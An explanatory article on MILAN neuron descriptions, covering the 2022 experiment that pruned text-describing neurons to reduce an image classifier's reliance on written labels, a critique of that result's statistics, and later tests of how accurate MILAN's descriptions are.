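# Pruning text neurons identified by MILAN to reduce an image classifier's reliance on spurious text

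## Misleading text in images and how MILAN describes neurons

MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) writes short English descriptions of individual neurons in networks that process images. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced it in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) and tested it on an image classifier, a network that sorts images into named classes. They had trained the classifier on images, half of which had the correct class name written on them. When they switched off 13 neurons whose descriptions mentioned text, the classifier became 4.9 percentage points more accurate on images where the written class name was random and mostly wrong.

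### How a classifier comes to rely on written text

Training a classifier on labelled examples adjusts the network's weights step by step so that its outputs match the labels more often, and the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that helps. Training does not distinguish what makes an animal a cow from what merely appears in most photographs of cows, such as green grass. The grass is a spurious feature, meaning that it tends to occur with the correct class in the training data but does not make an image a member of that class. Relying on it does not reduce accuracy while new images resemble the training images, but it causes errors when the feature no longer occurs with the class.

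Some datasets contain spurious text by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) examined an older, non-neural classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner, and the classifier relied on it. Removing the tag considerably lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The classifier's excellent test accuracy on horses had not revealed this reliance.

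ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs used to train many vision networks, has a similar flaw because some of its images have Chinese watermarks. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) stamped random strings of characters onto 998 images and measured the response of 20 widely used networks. Nearly all had output classes sensitive to Chinese characters, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes in one network. The affected classes included "carton", "broom" and "apron", which have nothing to do with writing. The classes most responsive to Latin letters included "web site" and "book jacket", for which text is fair evidence, so sensitivity to text is not in itself a fault.

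Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with written captions. In the best-known case of misleading text, they put a paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, calls this kind of manipulation a "typographic attack" and notes that it needs only pen and paper. The summary also explains that some CLIP neurons respond both to a thing and to text associated with it. One fires for piggy banks and for the string "$$$", so dollar signs on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

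OpenAI attributed the weakness to joint training on text and images, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) suggest more specifically that it arises because the text on products and signs in ordinary photographs often appears right beside the thing it names. In their tests, writing an arbitrary string onto ImageNet pictures lowered CLIP's accuracy from 56.7 to 33.0 per cent.

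Later models vary widely in how easily text misleads them. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The models had to choose only between the object and the word. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the note lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and one of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99.2 to 33.9 per cent. GPT-4o, a much larger system built around a language model, lost less than three points. However, many such systems still use CLIP-type models to process images, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) still treats these models' confusion by irrelevant text as a problem.

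Hernandez and colleagues modelled their dataset on the apple with the iPod label, but their classifier is much simpler than CLIP. It has ten classes and was not trained on captions. For this network, a class name written in the corner is one more visual pattern, which accompanies the right answer in half of the training images. In that respect, the text is closer to the horse tag than to the iPod label.

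### Neurons and ablation

The classifier is a convolutional network, which processes an image in layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights that slide across the layer's input. At each position, a filter produces one number, which is high where the local patch matches the pattern in its weights and low elsewhere. Together, these numbers form a map of activations over the image. A filter and its map make up a channel, and in work on MILAN a "neuron" (or "unit") is usually one channel. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to colours and edges. Those in later layers take the maps of earlier layers as input and can respond to wheels, faces or lettering.

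Ablating, or pruning, a neuron means setting its whole map to zero. The next layer takes a weighted sum of the maps it receives, so a map of zeros adds nothing, and the network computes its answer from the remaining maps with all other weights unchanged. If accuracy drops, the neuron was helping on those images, and if it rises, the neuron was pushing the network toward wrong answers.

Zeroing a neuron to remove one concept can also remove others, because a neuron may respond to several. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, inspected 128 neurons of a scene classifier by hand and found that 31 per cent of them fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

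One also has to know which neurons to ablate. Where the suspect feature is known, a direct measurement will do: Bykov and colleagues ranked the units in the last layer before the output of one network by how well their activations separated watermarked images from clean ones. They then trained a new classifier on top of that layer. Leaving out the most sensitive 0.5 per cent of units greatly reduced its dependence on Chinese characters. But this requires a suspicion to begin with, and a set of test images made to match it. A written description of every neuron would allow a search for any feature, including one that nobody had thought to test for. (In the pruning experiment the researchers did know what to look for, having planted the text themselves.)

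### Labels from a fixed list

Automatic labelling of neurons was not new in 2022. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had assembled Broden, a set of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of some 1,200 concepts appears: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Their method runs these images through a network and finds, for each neuron, the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. The regions above the threshold form a mask. The method then compares this mask with the human marking for every concept by means of an overlap score, intersection over union:

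IoU = (pixels in both the neuron's mask and the concept's region) / (pixels in at least one of them)

with both counts summed over the whole dataset. The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest score, and counts as a detector for that concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron that responds to something intelligible will score badly if Broden has no entry for it. One neuron in their examples received the label "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

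Mu and Andreas kept Network Dissection's scoring but allowed a larger set of labels. Their method, Compositional Explanations, joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. It builds formulas one concept at a time, keeping the ten best formulas at each step. Using a longer formula, they found that a neuron Network Dissection had labelled "bullring" responds to sports fields in general, though not to football fields. Allowing up to ten concepts per formula raised the average overlap score from 0.059 to 0.099.

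The concepts still came from the same kind of list. One neuron responded to vertical rails, which the annotations didn't cover, so the best available formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A person looking at the images can see the rails, but the formula doesn't include them, so a search through the labels for "rails" would miss the neuron. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaced the human annotations with model-generated ones, which lets users add whatever concepts they want to the list.

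### How MILAN writes a description

MILAN drops the list and generates a phrase word by word. It begins by collecting evidence about the neuron. In principle that evidence is the set of all image patches x on which the activation f(x) of the neuron exceeds some threshold η:

E = { x : f(x) > η }

This set is far too large to write down, so MILAN keeps the 15 images that activate the neuron most and sets η at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Each image comes with a mask showing where the neuron's activation exceeded η. These 15 masked images, called the exemplar set, are the only information MILAN uses about the neuron, so its description doesn't account for what the neuron does at moderate activations or what later layers do with its output.

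Two learned models then assign probabilities to a candidate description d. A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person shown the exemplar set would describe it as d. It is adapted from Show, Attend and Tell, which was made to caption single images. In MILAN, a separate pretrained image network converts each of the 15 images into a list of numbers. These numbers come from several of the network's layers, to capture both fine texture and overall content, and are weighted by the mask so that they reflect the highlighted regions. The captioning model uses all 15 lists to produce each word. A small language model, which takes no images as input, estimates p(d), the probability that a person would describe a neuron as d, regardless of which neuron it is.

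Both models learn from human descriptions. Existing caption collections were unsuitable because they describe whole scenes in single images, not what a set of regions has in common, so Hernandez and colleagues made their own collection, MILANNOTATIONS. It covers about 20,000 neurons from seven trained networks: four classifiers, two image generators and one network trained without labels. (The project page gives 17,000 neurons, but the paper's breakdown by network adds up to 20,272.) Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the 15 masked images for one neuron and summarised in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions. They had to pass a short qualification test and earned eight cents for a task of about half a minute. Three people described each neuron, giving about 60,000 descriptions. The three descriptions could differ in wording but agree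 in substance, as they did for one neuron described as "objects that are in pairs", "the edge of two round things next to each other" and "two of the same object next to each other".

The obvious next step would be to output whichever description has the highest p(d | E). The trouble is that vague phrases fit almost any set of images, and people use them often, so a captioning model tends to rate them highly. MILAN instead looks for a description that is much more probable given these images than it is in general. The quantity that expresses this is the pointwise mutual information between description and exemplar set, log p(d | E) − log p(d). In practice MILAN uses a weighted version:

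score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a neuron fires on lettering and has two candidate descriptions. The captioning model gives "objects" the higher probability, but "objects" is also a hundred times more common than the other as a description of neurons in general. The last three columns give the score (in natural logarithms) for different values of λ.

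| Candidate | p(d \| E) | p(d) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "objects" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1.70 | 0.69 |
| "words on signs" | 0.06 | 0.0005 | −2.81 | −1.29 | 4.79 |

With λ = 0, the vague phrase scores higher. Subtracting λ log p(d) gives every phrase a bonus that grows with its rarity, and λ = 0.2 is enough to put "words on signs" ahead. At that setting, a phrase a hundred times rarer than its rival can score higher only if its probability under the captioning model is no more than about 2.5 times lower (100 to the power 0.2 is roughly 2.5). At λ = 1 the limit would rise to a hundred times, but the descriptions would stop reading as English, because the full penalty on common wording also falls on words like "the".

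MILAN cannot score every possible phrase because the number is unlimited. Instead, it runs a beam search on the captioning model, extending partial phrases one word at a time and keeping only the 50 most probable at each step. From the final 50 candidates, MILAN outputs the one with the highest weighted score. The correction for vagueness can only reorder these candidates, so if none of them is about lettering, no value of λ will produce a phrase that is.

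MILAN's descriptions can be quite specific, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", though a specific description isn't necessarily correct. They are generally shorter than those written by the people it learned from. On neurons held out from training, MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the human ones.

Besides the pruning experiment, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to study which neurons matter most to an ImageNet classifier. Ablating neurons whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions hurt accuracy more than ablating neurons at random. They also audited 12 models trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. Using the descriptions, they found 142 neurons selective for human faces in these models, compared with 213 in the same architectures trained on the ordinary images.

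## The 2022 pruning experiment and the size of its effect

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues also compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones, but they call that comparison a sanity check. They argue that the final test of such a tool is whether people can act on its output. The pruning experiment is their most direct attempt to show that people can.

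### The dataset and the classifier

The researchers took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each. They wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of 500 images per class and left the other 500 unchanged. They held out a tenth of the images for validation, which left 9,000 for training. For the adversarial test set, they took another 100 images per class and wrote a randomly chosen class name on each. If all ten names were equally likely, about 100 of the 1,000 test images have the right name by chance and about 900 have a wrong one.

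The classifier was a ResNet18, a common 18-layer convolutional network built from residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. It started from random weights, so whatever it learned about text came from these 9,000 images. Training ran for at most 100 passes through the data and stopped early if the validation loss did not improve for four passes. Half of the validation images carry a correct written label, so a network that used these labels would have had a lower validation loss, and early stopping therefore did nothing to discourage reliance on text.

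### From descriptions to deletions

The procedure ran as follows.

1. MILAN described 1,024 neurons, namely the channels of the first convolutional layer and those at the end of each of the four groups of residual blocks. (In a standard ResNet18 these number 64, 64, 128, 256 and 512.)
2. The researchers kept every neuron whose description contained "text", "word" or "letter". There were 300 of these text neurons.
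3. They ablated each text neuron alone and recorded how far accuracy on the validation set dropped. This drop is the neuron's importance score:

   importance(i) = validation accuracy of the full network − validation accuracy without neuron i

4. They sorted the text neurons from least to most important and ablated them in that order, keeping earlier deletions in place and measuring accuracy as they went.

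A negative score means the network did better on the validation images without the neuron, and these neurons are removed first. The scores are coarse because, with 1,000 validation images, accuracy changes in steps of 0.1 points, so a difference of one or two images can decide a neuron's place in the order. A score from deleting one neuron also does not predict the effect of deleting several together. If two neurons respond to the same lettering, removing either one may not lower accuracy, but removing both may lower it a good deal.

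### How large the gain is

The classifier got 58.8 per cent of the adversarial test images right before any neurons were deleted and 63.7 per cent right after 13 were deleted, a gain of 4.9 percentage points. Hernandez and colleagues mostly write this gain as "4.9%", but they also give it as a 12 per cent reduction in the error rate. The two figures agree only if "4.9%" means percentage points, because the error rate fell from 41.2 to 36.3 per cent, and 4.9 / 41.2 is 0.119.

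The share of lost accuracy that pruning restores depends on the baseline, which is the accuracy the classifier could have achieved without misleading text. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* exists in two versions, posted in January and April 2022, that use different baselines. One is 69.9 per cent, for images without the spurious text, and the other is 80.8 per cent, for a model trained on non-spurious data. The table shows the gain relative to each baseline. It also includes the result of deleting eight neurons, a number the researchers reached by a different rule.

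| | No deletions | 8 deletions | 13 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the adversarial test set | 58.8% | 61.9% | 63.7% |
| Error rate | 41.2% | 38.1% | 36.3% |
| Relative reduction in the error rate | – | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Net gain in correct images (of 1,000) | – | 31 | 49 |
| Share of the 11.1-point gap to 69.9% recovered | – | 28% | 44% |
| Share of the 22.0-point gap to 80.8% recovered | – | 14% | 22% |

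The gap to 69.9 per cent is roughly the accuracy this classifier loses when an image contains misleading text, and deleting neurons might recover it. The gap to 80.8 per cent also includes the effect of what the network failed to learn about the objects because a written name so often made learning it unnecessary. Setting channels to zero can't supply that knowledge, so the smaller gap is the fairer measure of pruning as a technique. The larger gap is the relevant figure for anybody deciding whether to prune a flawed model or train a new one on clean data.

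Most of the loss remains on either measure. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment "does not completely eliminate the model's reliance on text features" and describe the result as partial mitigation.

### Whether the gain could be chance

A thousand test images is not many. The standard error of the starting accuracy, meaning the typical error from having drawn these particular images, is

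√(0.588 × 0.412 / 1000) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 points. If the accuracies before and after pruning came from separate sets of images, their difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and a gain of 4.9 would be only a little more than twice that.

But both accuracies come from the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. Let b be the number of images that only the pruned network gets right and c the number that only the original network gets right, so that b − c = 49. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired results, divides b − c by √(b + c) and treats a value above 1.96 as significant at the 5 per cent level. The gain would fall short only if b + c were more than 625, which would mean that deleting 13 of 1,024 channels had changed the outcome on more than six test images in ten. That seems very unlikely. For eight deletions, the net gain is 31 images and the limit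 on b + c is about 250, which is easier to exceed. The researchers report neither b nor c, so readers cannot run the test from the published figures.

This calculation assumes that the 13 neurons were fixed before anyone looked at the test results, but Hernandez and colleagues chose the number 13 using the adversarial test set. Accuracy fluctuates from one deletion to the next, so picking a high point captures some chance variation along with the real effect. The 4.9 points are therefore probably a slight overestimate, even for this one network.

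The researchers acknowledge that in practice nobody could test a model on an adversarial set after each deletion. They suggest instead tracking accuracy on the validation set and stopping at the last point before it declines for good. This gives eight deletions and a gain of 3.1 points. Because the adversarial images aren't used to rank the neurons or to choose how many to delete, 3.1 points is the better estimate of the gain for a user who had no such images. The estimate is still not fully independent of the adversarial results, since the researchers already had them when they proposed the rule, and they offer it as one option among several.

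Between the eighth and thirteenth deletions, accuracy on the adversarial set rose by a further 1.8 points, while accuracy on the validation set was past its peak. This pattern is what one would expect from deleting neurons that respond to the written labels, since those neurons should help when the label is right and hurt when it is wrong. If the deletions had improved the network generally, for example by removing noisy channels, both accuracies would more likely have risen. The evidence is thin, though, because 1.8 points is 18 images.

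### What the control rules out

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the descriptions mattered by running the same sorting and deletion on all the neurons, regardless of description. The procedure puts first the neurons that the network can best do without, and deleting those might improve almost any classifier a little. In this test, accuracy on the adversarial test set rose by less than one point.

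This is the most valuable comparison in the experiment. It also partly addresses the worry about picking a high point, since the control had the same chance of a lucky peak and produced no large one. The difference of about four points between the two runs must come from something about the 300 neurons that the keyword filter selected.

It is less certain why the filter helped. It would help even if the 300 neurons it selected only contained a larger proportion of label-responsive neurons than the other 724, so many of the 300 descriptions could be wrong and the result would look the same. The control also drew on all 1,024 neurons, 29 per cent of which were text neurons, so its early deletions may have included a few of them.

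The neurons' position in the network is another possible explanation. Deleting a channel near the input has different consequences from deleting one near the output, and the researchers found in their study of feature importance that neurons with particular kinds of description cluster in particular layers. If text neurons also cluster, the two runs may have deleted neurons at different depths, and some of the four points could be due to depth rather than text. A control run with the same number of deletions in each layer as the text run would remove this doubt.

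### Which neurons the filter picked out

Hernandez and colleagues take the count of 300 as confirmation that the network had devoted substantial capacity to the written labels. They do not report how many text neurons the same architecture has when trained on the same ten classes without the written labels, although they made a comparison of this kind in their audit of face-selective neurons. Photographs contain lettering anyway, and MILAN may mention text more often than it should, so the count alone does not show how many of the 300 exist because of the planted labels.

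The keyword filter may have been loose. The one text neuron that the researchers illustrate is described as "words and letters", which contains "word" and "letter" only as plurals, so the filter must have accepted longer forms of its keywords. If it did this by plain string matching, it would also have accepted a description such as "textured surfaces", because "textured" begins with "text". The researchers do not specify the matching rule.

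It also leaves open which images supplied the exemplar sets for this classifier, which affects how reliable a description mentioning text is. If the 15 images for each neuron came from the classifier's own training data, where about half the images have a class name in the corner, text would be visible in many exemplar sets whether or not the neuron responded to it. The masks should direct MILAN to the right region, but it is known to sometimes describe the surroundings of the highlighted regions instead, so some neurons would receive a text description by mistake. If the images came from ordinary ImageNet, this risk would be smaller, but the planted labels would be absent, and a neuron tuned closely to them might respond most strongly to something else. The researchers describe the illustrated neuron as selective for "airline and truck text", which could mean class names written in the corner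 or the lettering painted on aircraft and lorries.

### Why the most influential text neurons come last

Oddly, a neuron that responds strongly to the label is deleted near the end of the sequence. The validation images resemble the training images, and half of them carry a correct label, which the neuron helps the classifier use. Deleting the neuron therefore lowers validation accuracy, which gives it a high importance score.

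Suppose a hypothetical neuron responds strongly to the word "truck" in the corner of an image. Its score is 2.0 points because, without it, the network misclassifies 20 validation images that it used to get right. A second hypothetical neuron responds faintly to any lettering. Its score is −0.1 because, without it, the network gets one more validation image wrong but two others right. The procedure deletes the second neuron early and the first one very late, if at all. On the adversarial test set, however, the first neuron pushes a picture of a dog with "truck" written on it toward the wrong class.

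The 13 deleted neurons were therefore the least important of the 300 to the network when the text was helpful. Redundancy may explain why removing them still modestly improved adversarial accuracy. On a validation image with a label, the object and the written name favour the same class, so the network can lose one of several text-responsive channels without changing its answer. On most test images the object and the name favour different classes, and a small reduction in the name's influence can be enough to change the answer. The experiment does not test this explanation.

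The 4.9 points therefore do not measure the full contribution of text neurons to the classifier's errors. At that stage 287 of the 300 were still active, probably including the most influential. Deleting those first might have reduced errors further, or it might have damaged the network's ability to recognize objects, since a neuron can respond to several things.

A different score would have avoided the difficulty without adversarial images. About 500 of the validation images carry no text label. If deleting a neuron lowers accuracy on the labelled half but not on the unlabelled half, the network very likely uses the labels through that neuron, and pruning could have started with such neurons. This requires knowing which images carry text, but someone who searches the descriptions for "text" already suspects that some do.

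### Comparisons that are missing

The reported results come from one trained network. A second ResNet18 with different random starting weights would have different neurons, different descriptions and a different sequence of accuracies. The standard errors above account only for the choice of test images, so they don't measure how much the gain would vary between training runs. Five or ten runs of a small network on 9,000 images would have taken little compute.

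Deleting 13 text neurons drawn at random from the 300, many times over, would separate the effect of the filter from that of the sorting. The existing control only tests the sorting without the filter. If the random deletions helped nearly as much as the sorted sequence, most of the gain would come from the descriptions. If they didn't help at all, the gain would depend on using the filter and the sorting together. The researchers ran five trials with neurons in random order in their feature-importance experiment, but they report none for the text neurons.

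A comparison with a method that finds text neurons without using descriptions would be more important. The researchers wrote the labels themselves, so they could have passed each image through the network with and without its label and ranked the 1,024 neurons by how much their activations changed. Bykov and colleagues later used a similar measurement to find units sensitive to watermarks. Deleting the top 13 neurons in this ranking would show what a direct method achieves on this classifier, and checking how many of the 300 text neurons rank highly would show how often the descriptions were right. The experiment establishes that the descriptions were better than no information about the neurons, but not whether they were as good as the simplest direct test.

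Accuracy is also an indirect measure of reliance on text. The classifier was wrong about 30 per cent of the time even on images without the spurious text, by the lower of the two baselines, so many of its 412 errors on the adversarial test set probably had nothing to do with the labels. The share of wrong answers that match the written name is a more direct measure, and it should fall if pruning reduced reliance on text. The researchers do not report that share, or the pruned network's accuracy on images with no label, which would show whether pruning made the network worse at recognising objects.

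Finally, the experiment does not compare pruning with retraining. A user who knew about the text labels could drop the half of the training images that carry them, or cover the top-left corner of every image, and train again. The user could also retrain only the network's last layer on images without text labels. Pruning needs no further training, which may matter a good deal for a large model but matters little for a ResNet18 with ten classes. A model trained on non-spurious data reached 80.8 per cent accuracy, 17.1 points above the pruned network.

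## Tests of whether MILAN's descriptions are right, 2022 to 2026

The pruning method selects neurons by their MILAN descriptions, so how well it works on other networks depends on how often those descriptions are right. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues compared the descriptions with ones written by people, and MILAN's matched more closely than those from older labelling methods. Later researchers compared the descriptions with the neurons' activations instead, and MILAN did much worse by that measure.

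### Agreement with human descriptions

For the check in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the researchers trained MILAN on all the networks in MILANNOTATIONS except one. MILAN then described the neurons of the held-out network, and the researchers compared the results with what people had written about the same neurons. They measured agreement with BERTScore, which gives credit for similar meaning as well as for identical words. A language model called BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then matches each word w of MILAN's description d with the most similar word v of the human description h, and does the same in reverse:

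P = average over w in d of the highest cos(w, v) for any v in h

R = average over v in h of the highest cos(v, w) for any w in d

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. P falls when MILAN adds something the person did not mention, and R falls when MILAN omits something they did. Almost any two English phrases get a high raw score, so users often rescale BERTScore to put unrelated phrases near zero. Hernandez and colleagues probably rescaled theirs, since some of their scores are as low as 0.01.

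On four held-out classifiers, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and Compositional Explanations no more than 0.03. The captioning model without the correction for vagueness scored between 0.27 and 0.34, so the correction helped on every network, though by only 0.01 on one. Some of MILAN's lead over the older methods comes from its writing style. MILAN learned from descriptions by the same pool of annotators who wrote the reference phrases, whereas Compositional Explanations produces logical formulas, which don't resemble the way people describe pictures.

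The annotators agreed with each other less than MILAN agreed with them, with average scores from 0.17 to 0.27 depending on the network. This does not mean MILAN is more accurate than a person, because a model trained on thousands of descriptions tends toward the most typical wording, which probably resembles any one person's phrase more closely than two people's phrases resemble each other. MILAN used about 1,000 different words on held-out neurons, and the annotators used about 4,600. Low agreement among people who saw the same images also makes a score of 0.35 hard to interpret, because either a correct description in different words or a wrong description could receive it.

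BERTScore can also be misleading for individual pairs of descriptions. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) lists examples from MILAN in which "doors" and "wall" score 0.858, although they are different things, while "blue areas in pictures" and "blue skies" score only 0.552.

Hernandez and colleagues illustrate three kinds of failure. MILAN described a neuron as "noodle dishes" when its images showed yellow and green animals, food and instruments. It described sea life as "similar color patterns", and a neuron that fired on the crowd at sports events as "athletes". A description as vague as "similar color patterns" would make the keyword filter miss a neuron that responds to text. Errors like the other two could also make the filter select neurons that have nothing to do with text.

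### What the top images leave out

MILAN and the annotators worked from the same 15 images for each neuron, so agreement between them shows at most that MILAN summarised those images well. It is not evidence of how the neuron behaves on other images.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, make this objection precise. They show that judging a description by the top images alone measures only recall, the share of the neuron's strong activations that the description covers. Suppose a neuron fires only on cats and dogs. Its top images all show animals, so "animals" has perfect recall, as "pets" does, even though the neuron ignores bears and flamingos. To test whether a measure can detect this error, they took neurons with a known concept and doubled the set of images counted as showing it by adding random ones. A sound measure should fall after this change, but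 recall never did.

For the pruning method, the equivalent error would be describing a neuron that fires on red lettering as "text". The description would fit every top image, but the neuron might not respond to the class names in the corner, and deleting it would then not make the classifier less reliant on them.

Human ratings of finished descriptions usually have the same limitation. Describe-and-Dissect (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) uses large pretrained models to caption the images that most activate a neuron, then a language model to condense the captions into a label. Raters preferred these labels to MILAN's, but they judged them against highly activating images. Their ratings are therefore evidence that better captioning models summarise such images better, but little evidence about the rest of a neuron's behaviour.

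### Stability under small changes to the images

If a description captures what a neuron does, its meaning should stay the same when the images change in ways a person cannot see. Srivastava and colleagues added random noise to the images from which MILAN draws its exemplar sets and had MILAN describe the same neurons again. The network was VGG16, an older 16-layer convolutional network, trained to recognise scenes. The pictures looked unchanged even at the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.05 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. To decide when a description's meaning had changed, the researchers judged 500 pairs of descriptions by hand and chose a BERTScore cutoff of 0.642, at which false positives and false negatives were equally common.

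In the last convolutional layer, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changed 29 per cent of MILAN's descriptions, and noise of 0.05 changed 42 per cent. The figures for Network Dissection were 6 and 18 per cent, although those count any change of label, even between near-synonyms. The difference may arise because MILAN relies on the 15 top-ranked images for each neuron, and a little noise can reorder the ranking and replace some of them, while Network Dissection adds up overlap across a whole dataset. MILAN's descriptions were more stable in earlier layers. With noise of 0.05, the average BERTScore between old and new descriptions was 0.84 in an early layer and 0.74 in the last.

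A changed description affects the pruning method only if it gains or loses one of the keywords, and the researchers did not count such cases. A neuron whose description changes from "doors" to "buildings", for example, stays outside the filter. Their supplement does show one description that gained a keyword, changing from "signs and grids" to "red colored object with text". Although this example appears among the noise results, random noise probably did not cause the change. The caption attributes it to "untargeted data poisoning", and elsewhere the paper mostly uses "untargeted" for perturbations designed to alter descriptions. The example shows that details of the images can affect whether a neuron is included in the text group, but not how often ordinary noise would change this.

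A description that changes between runs isn't necessarily wrong. A neuron that responds to both signs and grids might get either description, and both would be partly right. One way to separate dependable labels from accidental ones is to resample the images many times and track which labels recur. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does this with 100 resamples for Network Dissection and for CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses CLIP to match neurons with words. The same procedure would show which of the 300 text neurons in the pruning experiment keep a keyword in nearly every resample.

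### Testing descriptions with generated images

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, tested descriptions without any human wording as a standard. They gave each description to Stable Diffusion XL, a model that generates images from text, and had it produce 50 images. They then ran these images through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and compared the neuron's average activation on each. Their main score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simple meaning here:

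AUC = (pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image) / (all pairs of one generated and one control image)

A score of 1 means every generated image ranks above every control image, and an irrelevant description would average 0.5. The researchers first tried the test on output neurons, whose correct description is the class name. Correct names scored 0.98 or 0.99 and randomly chosen names 0.44 to 0.49, so the test can be used to distinguish correct descriptions from unrelated ones when the concept is an ordinary object.

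They then compared MILAN with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. INVERT gives each neuron the dataset label whose images the neuron best separates from the rest. The table gives the average AUC for 50 random neurons in the second-to-last layer of each network.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
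| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels to maximise AUC. CLIP-Dissect doesn't choose labels this way, but it still beats MILAN by at least 0.25 on every network. Scores vary a good deal between neurons. On ResNet18 their standard deviation is 0.23, so the average has a standard error of about 0.03 (0.23 / √50). By this calculation, MILAN's average is clearly above chance (0.5) on three of the six networks and indistinguishable from chance on the other three.

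The ResNet18 result is the most relevant because the pruned classifier had the same architecture. If good descriptions score 0.93 and useless ones 0.5, an average of 0.61 would mean that roughly one description in four was good. MILAN's scores stayed near 0.5 in the earlier layers of that network, and most of the layers it described for the pruning experiment were earlier ones.

The test may underrate MILAN's descriptions. Kopf and colleagues point out that MILAN often produces abstract descriptions, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator has trouble drawing. A correct description could therefore get a low score. They add that vagueness is a fault in itself, since people have to understand the description too. Descriptions of text neurons should be less affected, because "words and letters" gives an image generator something definite to draw.

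The score also favours narrow descriptions. If a neuron fires on all cats, images of black cats will activate it strongly, and "black cat" will score as well as "cat". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested for this bias by randomly removing half of the images that a correct concept covers, which should lower the score. The AUC as used in *CoSy* fell noticeably in only 53 per cent of cases, well below the 90 per cent they require. CoSy's second score, based on the difference in mean activation, also failed. This bias would work against MILAN if its descriptions are too broad, but researchers disagree about whether they are. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) say in *LINE* that MILAN's descriptions are often too specific.

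CoSy scores can also depend on the choice of image generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues' labelling method uses a generator to try out candidate labels, and its CoSy scores dropped when it and CoSy no longer used the same generator. They left MILAN out of their main comparison, so it is unknown how much MILAN's scores would change. None of these objections seems large enough to explain the gap of 0.32 on ResNet18, but they make it unsafe to read 0.61 as a measure of how many descriptions are right.

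### Activations across all images

Correlation passes both checks that recall and the CoSy scores fail. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used it to choose methods for a study with human raters. They had SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimate whether the description applied to each image in the ImageNet validation set, then correlated these estimates with the neuron's activations. The correlation is high only if, across the whole range of images, the neuron fires when the described thing is present and not when it is absent.

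MILAN scored lowest of the eight single-concept methods on both networks. The table shows six of them, including MAIA (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024). In MAIA, a language model runs its own experiments on a neuron, for example by generating and editing images.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
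| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| Linear Explanations (with SigLIP) | 0.241 | 0.297 |

A correlation of 0.092 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation, and even the best method accounts for only about 6 per cent on ResNet-50. Any short phrase leaves out most of what these neurons do. Network Dissection beats MILAN on this test, although MILAN had clearly beaten it in agreement with human wording. The most likely reason is that MILAN's phrases sound natural to people as descriptions of the images that activate a neuron most, but predict its other activations poorly.

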